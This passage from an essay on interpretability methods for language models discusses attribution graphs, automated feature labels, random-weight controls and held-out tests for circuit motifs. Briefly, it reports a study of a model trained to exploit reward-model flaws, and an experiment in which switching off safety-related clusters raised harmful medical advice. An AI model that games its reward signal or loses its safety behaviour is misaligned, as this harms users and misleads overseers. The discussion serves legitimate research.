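The same problem affects the choice of graphs to read. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs for sentences from Wikipedia and had GPT-5.4 rate how interesting each was. Its instructions cited findings by Lindsey and colleagues, including the hidden Texas step, as examples of what should score highly. The researchers used the ratings to narrow the graphs to ten, and found two of those interesting. In one, Gemma-2-2B completes "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Features for rivers are active although the prompt doesn't mention water, and the model goes on to write "Fork of the Flathead River". Patel and colleagues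 suggest that the model was planning ahead. But a fork can be a branch of a river, so river features could help the model predict "Fork" even if it hadn't planned the words after it. Readers may also bring expectations to the label "planning" from its long use for people.

*ADAG* fixes fewer categories in advance. For each neuron, it calculates how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activation, and how much the neuron contributed to each likely output. If *a* is the cosine similarity between two neurons' input profiles on a prompt and *b* is the similarity between their output profiles, their overall similarity is

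2*ab* / (*a* + *b*)

with negative values of *a* or *b* set to zero. With *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.1, this gives 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5. Neurons that respond to the same words but have different effects therefore tend to end up in different clusters.

The researchers still set the number of clusters by hand, using 64 for questions about state capitals and 20 for a study of harmful medical advice. They also choose the capacity, in Cummins's sense, by choosing the prompts. A language model then labels the clusters. Its instructions include a worked example in which a cluster that responds to Dallas gets the label "Texas", which is very close to one of the clusters it has to label.

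### Agreement with human labels

None of the main comparisons with people measures how often a person and a program put the same two features together. Instead, the researchers test how useful each set of labels is:

| Test | Human | Automated | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redirecting other states' prompts to "Austin" (probe prompting) | 38 of 49 | 40 of 49 | 0 of 49 (shuffled labels) |
| Picking the feature that belongs to a group (LLM annotation) | 66.6% | 93.4% | 22.1% (random groups) |
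| Picking the texts that activate a group (LLM annotation) | 81.8% | 83.2% | 54.7% (random groups) |
| Predicting a group's inputs from its description (neuron clusters) | 0.779 | 0.774 | not given |
| Predicting a group's effects on outputs from its description (neuron clusters) | 0.648 | 0.812 | not given |

In the second row, from Patel and colleagues, GPT-5 mini's groups score much higher than people's on 15 graphs. A judge read a description of a group and had to pick the one feature that belonged to it from ten feature descriptions. The score may overstate the difference, because GPT-5 mini wrote the feature descriptions, used them to form its groups, and acted as judge. If it tends to read certain examples in a certain way, its own groups would look coherent. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same ranking as judges, so favouritism by one judge is unlikely. But GPT-5 mini's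 groups may still have an advantage because they were formed from the same kind of descriptions that the test uses.

The wrong answer options in this test also came from ungrouped features. GPT-5 mini left out features that seemed to fit nowhere, but a person may leave out a Texas feature that fits because she already has enough of them. That makes her groups harder to tell apart from the ungrouped features. When GPT-5 mini grouped about as many features as people did, its score fell to between 81% and 83%. On the third row's test, which uses example texts instead of feature descriptions, GPT-5 mini and people did about equally well.

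In a test on addition, these scores were a poor guide to mechanism. Across about 200 prompts, only 12 of 1,885 supernodes were named for an arithmetic mechanism. Most were named for digits or symbols in the prompt, and none of the example graphs showed the lookup or magnitude steps that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Haiku. Yet a sample of these graphs scored 87% on the test of picking the right feature, where guessing would score 10%. Patel and colleagues conclude that the scores measure whether a group is coherent, not whether it reveals structure. The scarcity of mechanism names is also mild evidence against the worry that a language model will impose whatever mechanism it has read about.

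The last two rows come from *ADAG*, which used eight supernodes that people had already selected. A human expert and a language model each described what activates each supernode and which outputs it promotes. Each description was then used to predict the measured values, and its score is the correlation between the two. The language model's descriptions scored higher for outputs and about the same for inputs. But the model had 20 attempts at each description, and the researchers kept the one with the highest score. For outputs, the same Claude model wrote the descriptions and made the predictions, so its descriptions may have scored well partly because it predicts more accurately from its own phrasing.

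Good descriptions don't guarantee stable labels either. *ADAG*'s appendix has two sets of labels for the clusters from the capitals task. Cluster 13 is "Oklahoma Tulsa" in one and "Ohio Oklahoma" in the other. Cluster 8 is labelled as suppressing "factual city answers" in one and "Phoenix Arizona" in the other. If we matched motifs by label, we could put cluster 8 under a general heading or one about Arizona, depending on which set we used.

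### Whether the labels predict effects

The swaps in the table's first row are less open to shared bias, because success depends on what the model outputs. Birardi and Paulo tried to make prompts about the other 49 states produce "Austin". They suppressed features for the original state and amplified ones from the Dallas graph, the only graph in their set with a published human annotation. Swaps succeeded about equally often with human and automated labels. When they shuffled the names of the human supernodes, so that they amplified the wrong features, no swap worked.

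The shuffled features had less than a third of the influence of the correctly labelled ones, which may explain some of the failures. But influence alone isn't enough, because the 100 most influential features worked for only 6 states even though they had about ten times the influence of the human selection.

These totals overstate the advantage of labels over influential features. For each state, the labelled methods had seven combinations of city, state and capital features to try and needed only one to work, while the influential features had a single combination. The success rates per combination were 30% for automated labels, 26% for human labels and 12% for the 100 most influential features. By this count, labels improve the success rate by a factor of two or three, instead of six or seven.

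The swaps also select features by concept, such as every supernode for the state, rather than by role. They are good evidence that "Texas" is the right name for a group, but much weaker evidence about whether "dictionary", "concept" and "say X" are the right roles.

Some failed interventions suggest that a label was wrong. In a swap from Windows to Oculus, Birardi and Paulo amplified features labelled as the company, hoping that the model would name Oculus's founder, Palmer Luckey. The model instead produced "Rift", the name of the company's headset. They infer that the "company" features represent the product, though they proposed this explanation after seeing the result.

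In *ADAG*'s study of medical advice, several labels would have led to the wrong prediction. The prompt sometimes tricks Llama 3.1 8B into telling a user to take unidentified pills, and 28% of its responses were harmful without any intervention. Switching off a cluster labelled "pills safety redirect" raised this to 88%, as the label would suggest. But switching off "medication safety deflection" reduced it to zero, and doubling "safety refusal trigger" raised it to 66%. Each figure comes from only 50 responses, but these differences are large. A catalogue that grouped the three clusters as "safety" steps would combine parts with opposite effects.

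### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis that didn't correct for the large number of comparisons found apparent brain activity. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability methods can produce similar artefacts, and proposes testing them on a network with the same architecture but random weights. This is like using a null model for motif counts, except that we randomise the network instead of the graph.

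Suppose we score a method on a trained network and on 19 randomised copies. If the method doesn't distinguish between them, each of the 20 networks is equally likely to have the highest score, so the trained one will come first only 5% of the time.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of comparison on feature labels in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. A language model described each feature from examples, then used the description to judge whether the marked words in a text activated the feature.

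Labels for features in random networks often scored about as well as labels for features in trained ones. The gap was clearer in the smallest models, and the scores overlapped in the largest. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared. Features in random networks therefore seem to be labelable because these networks preserve information about which word they received.

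A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the input to a layer is *x* = *Dz*, where *z* lists the active concepts and has only a few non-zero entries. If the layer multiplies its input by a random matrix *W*, the result is

*Wx* = (*WD*)*z*

The same few entries of *z* are still active, and only the directions that represent them have changed. An autoencoder could therefore find a "Texas" feature in a network that has learned nothing about Texas.

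Heap and colleagues found that features in later layers responded to a wider variety of words in trained models than in random ones, where they stayed tied to one or a few, and they don't conclude that trained models' features are meaningless. The difference suggests that labels naming a single word, such as Birardi and Paulo's "dictionary" role, are the weakest evidence of something learned. A label like "say a capital" also implies an effect on the output, which we can test.

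Comparing a trained model with one that has random weights is a weak test, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges. A trained model that got from Dallas to Austin without an intermediate step would still differ from a random one in many ways, so passing the test wouldn't show that "two-step" is the right label. To show that, we need to know whether an annotator would apply the label even if the graph didn't support it.

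### A blinded test with scrambled graphs

We could find out by taking 50 real graphs and making two altered copies of each. In one copy, we would swap feature descriptions between nodes in similar positions. In the other, we would rewire the edges but keep their direction and the number of edges at each node. Annotators would not know which graphs were real. They would group the features and either choose a role from a fixed list or answer "no clear mechanism". Some would see the prompt and the model's answer as well as the graph, and others would see only the graph.

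Suppose labelers call 40 of the 50 real graphs "two-step", but also 30 of the 50 rewired ones. The label then multiplies the odds that a graph is real by only 40/30, or 1.33. If they gave that label to 5 of the rewired graphs instead, the factor would be 40/5, or 8.

The study should also measure agreement between annotators, corrected for chance. Cohen's kappa does this:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

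Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If two annotators each call 80% of graphs "two-step", they will agree on 68% by chance. If they actually agree on 84%, *κ* is 0.5. We would have to calculate *κ* separately for real and scrambled graphs. If people and language models agreed equally well on both, their agreement would come from the prompts or from shared expectations, not from the structure of the graphs.

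Nobody appears to have published such a study. The nearest controls are the shuffled names used by Birardi and Paulo and the random groups used by Patel and colleagues, but both sets of researchers altered the groups after the labelling. These controls therefore show that good labels do better than bad ones, without measuring how often an annotator finds a convincing mechanism in a meaningless graph. With language models as annotators, labelling 50 real graphs and 100 altered ones would cost around $90, because the pipeline used by Patel and colleagues costs about 60 cents for a dense graph.

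### What labels can do that overlap cannot

Even an unreliable label can suggest an experiment. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in reward models, which score a model's responses during training. They found a feature that responds to descriptions of those flaws. It was also active in all 100 user-assistant conversations they tried, but in only one of the same 100 texts without the conversation format. Given the label, this suggested that what the model had learned about the flaws influenced its ordinary replies. One supposed flaw was that reward models give higher scores to poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. When Lindsey and colleagues inhibited this feature and related ones, the probability that the model would add such a verse fell from about 48% to 12%. The feature's place in the graph and its overlap with other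 graphs would not have suggested which behaviour to test.

Labels can also group prompts whose middle steps are about different things. Birardi and Paulo developed their rules on state capitals, then applied them to questions that go from a character to a book to its author, from a product to a company to its founder, and from a painting to its painter to the painter's first name. If the middle steps share a functional role, replacing only the middle step should redirect the answer in all four cases. This replacement redirected the answer for 24% of pairs with states and 63% with books, but only 9% with companies and 1% with painters. Random sets of features, with several attempts per pair, succeeded in 8% of cases with companies and 1% with painters.

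The shared role therefore supports a prediction about books that we could not have made from feature overlap. The same prediction mostly fails for companies and painters. This could be because the labels identified the wrong features, the transcoder didn't capture the right ones, or the model doesn't answer those questions in two steps.

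## Evidence from prediction on new prompts

Swapping the middle step in the prompts about books, companies and painters tested whether the motif predicts the effect of an intervention. A motif might also help us predict when the model will make a mistake, or which features will appear in a graph nobody has drawn yet. A motif that helps with one of these predictions can be useless for another.

### Predicting mistakes from graph statistics

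Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, tested whether graphs of faulty reasoning differ from graphs of correct reasoning. They had Llama 3.1 8B write out its reasoning on three tasks: Boolean expressions such as "(True and False) or True", arithmetic with several operations, and school word problems. They drew an attribution graph for each step and reduced it to a list of numbers of three types:

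- overall statistics, such as how many features remain after pruning and how confident the model is in its next token
- node statistics, such as how active and influential the features are, and which layers they are in
- topological statistics, such as the density of edges, whether a few nodes act as hubs, and the shortest path from prompt to output

They trained a classifier on these numbers and tested it on steps it had not seen. AUROC, their main score, is the probability that the classifier rates a random incorrect step as more suspicious than a random correct one, so guessing gives 50%. The classifier scored 92% on arithmetic, 76% on Boolean expressions and 70% on word problems. The best of ten simpler methods, which used the model's confidence or its raw activations, scored 76%, 59% and 63%.

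These scores are less useful in practice than they sound, because only about 12 in every 1,000 arithmetic steps were wrong. At the setting that catches 95% of mistakes, the classifier also flags 37% of correct steps, so per 1,000 steps it would catch about 11 mistakes and raise about 366 false alarms.

The main results use a graph drawn at the last token of each step, after the model has written any mistake. Zhao and colleagues repeated the test with the graph from the end of the previous step. The score fell from 92% to 86% for arithmetic and from 76% to 69% for Boolean expressions, and stayed at 70% for word problems. These scores are a better measure of prediction and are still well above chance.

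The classifier did much worse when they trained it on one task and tested it on another:

| Trained on | Tested on Boolean | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 75.9 | 69.6 | 44.4 |
| Arithmetic | 61.6 | 92.5 | 57.0 |
| Word problems | 45.8 | 55.1 | 70.2 |
| Best simpler method | 58.8 | 76.5 | 62.6 |

Only one of the six transfers, from arithmetic to Boolean expressions, beat the best simpler method. A classifier trained on all three tasks did nearly as well on arithmetic as the specialised one, and slightly better on word problems, but this shows only that one classifier can learn several sets of warning signs. The category "graph of a mistaken step" therefore seems to support predictions within a task, but only poorly across tasks.

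The results also give little support to structural matching. Removing the topological statistics lowered performance on arithmetic by only 1.6 points, while removing the node statistics lowered it by 4.2. The three types of statistic probably overlap, so these losses may understate what each contributes, but two graphs with the same shape can still differ in the properties that mattered most here.

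Zhao and colleagues also used their graphs to choose interventions. Llama had gotten 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7) wrong by multiplying 7 by 14 before finishing the addition. When they suppressed a feature associated with multiplication, the model added first and got the right answer, 147. They fixed another mistake by strengthening a multiplication feature. Two successes are too few to estimate how often such repairs would work.

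A follow-up, *CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), applied the method to code written by a version of Gemma-2-2B, with one graph per line. Classifiers trained and tested on the same language scored 80% for Python, 68% for Java and 72% for C++. Classifiers trained on one language and tested on another scored only 53% to 62%, even though the programming problems were the same in all three languages. *CodeCircuit* calls this transfer robust because it always beat the model's confidence in its own output, which scored 51% to 56%. That seems generous, since on Python the classifier trained on C++ kept only about a tenth of the Python classifier's advantage over guessing.

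Graph statistics can also predict how well a linear probe works. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* reports a rank correlation of 0.91 between the predicted and actual accuracy of probes for four concepts at every layer of Gemma-2-2B. The combinations of concept and layer in the test set were not in the training data, but the predictor could be trained on toxicity at layer 15 and tested on toxicity at layer 14. From the middle layers on, graphs for neighbouring layers had a Jaccard similarity of about 0.9, so this may be closer to interpolating between similar graphs than to predicting accuracy for new ones. Excluding every layer of one concept from training would be a harder test.

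### Stable circuits and accuracy

A model that uses one circuit for every version of a task might generalise better than one that switches between circuits. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, tested this idea with "soft" circuits, which give every edge *e* a score instead of including or excluding it:

*c*(*e*) = average of (*L* without *e* − *L* with *e*)

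Here *L* measures the model's performance on a prompt. Two circuits are *α*-equivalent if the rank correlation between their edge scores is at least *α*. This is a version of the shared-features criterion that accounts for how much each edge matters.

Sun divided addition into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each of the two numbers, and found a soft circuit for each in Gemma-2-2B. At a threshold of *α* = 0.6, the subtasks formed about five families, such as sums of equally long numbers and sums whose first number is longer. The number of families depends heavily on the threshold. It rises from one at 0.4 towards 64 as *α* approaches 1, and 80% of the families appear between 0.58 and 0.79. The five families also appear in a plot of the circuits that uses no threshold, which is some evidence that they are not arbitrary.

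Gemma's circuits for adding a long number to a short one fell into a different family from its circuits for the same sum reversed, though the two should be treated the same if Gemma had learned that order doesn't matter in addition. For some pairs, accuracy also differed by more than 20 percentage points, so the families are associated with differences in accuracy. But we could also have sorted the sums by their numbers of digits without finding any circuits. To show that the circuits add something, we would need to test whether the families predict accuracy better than the numbers of digits do.

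The Boolean results also show that a change of circuit doesn't predict mistakes unless we already know whether the task calls for one. Sun found that adding parentheses to expressions containing only "not" made phi-1.5, a small model from Microsoft, use significantly different circuits and reduced its performance by 40%. Adding them to expressions containing both "not" and "and" also changed the circuits, but performance held steady. Sun's reasonable explanation is that parentheses should make no difference in the first case but can change the answer in the second, so a good model should switch circuits only in the second.

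### When one prediction succeeds and another fails

Interventions can help predict mistakes on unfamiliar prompts. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) takes algorithms that earlier work had proposed for five tasks and uses familiar prompts to locate the algorithms' variables in Llama-3-8B. It then changes the prompts in ways that should not affect the task, such as adding typos or rewording the question.

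For each changed prompt, they copied the variable's value into several familiar prompts and checked whether the model responded as the algorithm requires. If it often didn't, they predicted that the model would get the changed prompt wrong. Of the methods they compared, this one did best on 8 of 10 kinds of change. For indirect-object prompts with names from another language, it had an AUROC of 99.7%, compared with 76.7% for the model's confidence.

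A category defined by intervention effects can therefore predict mistakes, but it doesn't always. Huang and colleagues found that some early-layer representations predicted mistakes poorly despite near-perfect results on interchange interventions. They suggest that the model easily computes the variables these representations encode, whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

A component can also predict a model's behaviour on new prompts without causing it. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) trained models to classify strings of parentheses using data that fitted two rules. A model could check whether there were as many opening as closing parentheses, or whether they were properly nested. The string ")(" passes only the first test. Models with a certain kind of attention head usually followed the nesting rule on new strings, yet in one version of the experiment,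 ablating those heads left this behaviour unchanged. A motif catalogue that included only parts with causal effects would leave out these heads, even though they help predict which rule a model has learned.

Predicting which parts will appear in a new circuit is a separate problem. Li and Subramani found that whole components recurred reliably but were not specific to a task, while neurons were specific to a task but did not recur reliably. They measured specificity on examples they had not used to find the circuits, so reusing the same prompts doesn't explain the contrast.

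*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) describes a way to form categories from circuits alone. The researchers grouped prompts by their attribution scores in GPT-2, found a circuit for each group, and tested it on held-out prompts. When they mixed prompts from different tasks, every group contained prompts from only one task. This suggests the groups are not arbitrary, but we could have formed the same ones from the task names. Groups that split a single task in an unexpected way would be more useful.

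### Planning, defined so that it can fail

Most functional roles in this literature have loose definitions. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen give one that a model can clearly fail to meet. A model plans a word only if it has an internal representation of that word that

- causes it to write the word later, after at least one other token (forward planning), and
- causes it to write earlier words that prepare for it (backward planning).

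One experiment tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should continue with "an", because the word that follows, "accountant", starts with a vowel. The two smallest models always predicted "a", which is more common in English. The largest predicted "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it.

Hanna and Ameisen identified planning features without using interventions, so changing those features was a real test. A feature qualified if it was active on "is" and either promoted the planned word, such as "accountant", or had that word in at least five of the ten texts that activated it most. Setting these features to zero made "an" less likely on prompts the model had got right, and multiplying them by five made it more likely on prompts it had got wrong. Multiplying random features did not help. The effects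 were much weaker when the researchers held all other features fixed, so the "accountant" features seem to work partly through later features that promote "an".

But neither intervention had much effect when the right answer was "a", although the model had about as many planning features on those prompts. So to predict what will happen if we suppress a planning feature, we need to know whether the right answer differs from the model's usual choice, not just that the graph contains the feature.

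The definition carried over to some new cases and not others:

- **"Is" or "are".** After "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", the model should write "is" before "1". The results were similar, with effects only on prompts that needed "is".
- **"El" or "la".** No model chose the Spanish article "la" in more than 60% of the cases that needed it. The models had few planning features for this task, and changing them did little.
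- **Rhyming couplets.** Replacing the rhyme features at the end of the first line gave the new rhyme about 40% of the time in the larger models, which is evidence of forward planning. But the words they wrote on the way to the new rhyme did not make it any easier to reach, so there was little sign of backward planning.
- **Animals in stories.** In some models, a probe could predict fairly well which animal the model was about to introduce. Yet when Hanna and Ameisen copied in the final-token activations from another prompt, the model switched to that prompt's animal less than 10% of the time.

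A looser definition of planning, which counts whatever a probe can predict, would have included the animals. The river features that Patel and colleagues found before "Fork" are also only a possible case of planning until someone suppresses them and checks whether the words change.

In the successful cases, Hanna and Ameisen describe a motif in which features for the planned word activate other features, which then determine the words that come before it. But they conclude that models learn to plan separately for different tasks, rather than using a single planning circuit. Finding this motif for "accountant" is therefore a good reason to look for it with other nouns, but only weak evidence that it will appear in poetry.

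### A held-out test

A more direct test would compare predictions made using a motif with predictions made without it.

1. **Fix the criterion and its threshold.** A graph is two-step if at least 30% of the influence of the item named in the question passes through features for a middle item, such as a state or a company.
2. **Sort a first set of prompts.** We use 100 questions about state capitals and 100 about company founders. Suppose that 100 of the 200 graphs are two-step.
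3. **Measure the property we want to predict.** We replace the features for each middle item and record whether the answer changes as expected. Suppose it does for 80 of the two-step graphs and 20 of the others.
4. **Sort a second set and write down predictions.** We draw graphs for 200 new prompts, again half on each topic, and find that 100 are two-step. Before any intervention, we predict success for 80% of these and 20% of the others.
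5. **Run the interventions and score the predictions.**

We need two baselines. Suppose that in the first set, 62 of the 100 swaps for capitals succeeded and 38 of the 100 for founders. Someone who knew only the topic would predict 62% for capitals and 38% for founders. Someone who divided the prompts at random would predict about 50% for each group.

A suitable score is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the predicted probability of success and *y* is 1 if the swap succeeds and 0 if it fails. Lower scores are better. Suppose swaps in the second set succeed for 75 of the 100 two-step graphs and 25 of the 100 others. The two-step graphs then add 75 × 0.2² + 25 × 0.8² = 19 to the total. The others also add 19, so the average is 38/200 = 0.19.

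| Grouping (invented data) | Predicted success | Observed success | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step or not | 80% and 20% | 75% and 25% | 0.190 |
| Topic | 62% and 38% | 58% and 42% | 0.245 |
| Random halves | about 50% each | about 50% each | about 0.250 |

In this example, the motif predicts much better than the topic, which is hardly better than chance. We could also shuffle the two-step labels within each topic many times. If the real labels predict better than almost all the shuffled ones, the motif adds information that the topic doesn't provide. To test predictions about mistakes or features, we would follow the same steps but record whether the model answers correctly or whether a particular feature appears.

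### Agreement without prediction

Suppose two annotators label the second set, using two labels equally often and agreeing on 196 of the 200 graphs. Cohen's kappa is (0.98 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.96, which is excellent. But they call nearly all the graphs about capitals "geographical lookup" and nearly all those about founders "business knowledge". Their labels follow the topic, so predictions based on them will score about 0.245, no matter how closely the annotators agree.

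A reproducible finding may not settle which interpretation is right. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) discusses two readings of how a translation model handles gender. The model may use a person's profession as a proxy for gender, or it may use gender directly. Both readings are reproducible, but they predict different behavior on unfamiliar inputs, so we have to test the model on such inputs to choose between them.

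### Circular predictions

The swap failed on 25 two-step graphs in the invented second set. If we decided that those graphs weren't two-step after all, the success rate would rise from 75% to 100%. We could do this with any model and any motif, so the perfect score wouldn't be evidence of a shared motif.

As with the definition of projectibility, an effect we use to identify a motif can't also count as a successful prediction about it. We risk counting the same effect twice when we make claims about planning, because both conditions for planning are about causes. Hanna and Ameisen avoided that in their test on "a" and "an" by choosing the features with a separate rule.

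Another way to avoid it is to define the motif by one intervention and predict the result of a second, which has to be different enough that its result could surprise us. For example, the second could use a new question, "the largest city in the state containing Dallas is". If the same Texas features provide the middle step here, replacing them with California features should change the answer from Houston to Los Angeles. This prediction could easily fail, because the model might answer questions about largest cities without using those features. Repeating the original replacement at half the strength would be a weaker test, since we could probably guess the result from the full-strength version.
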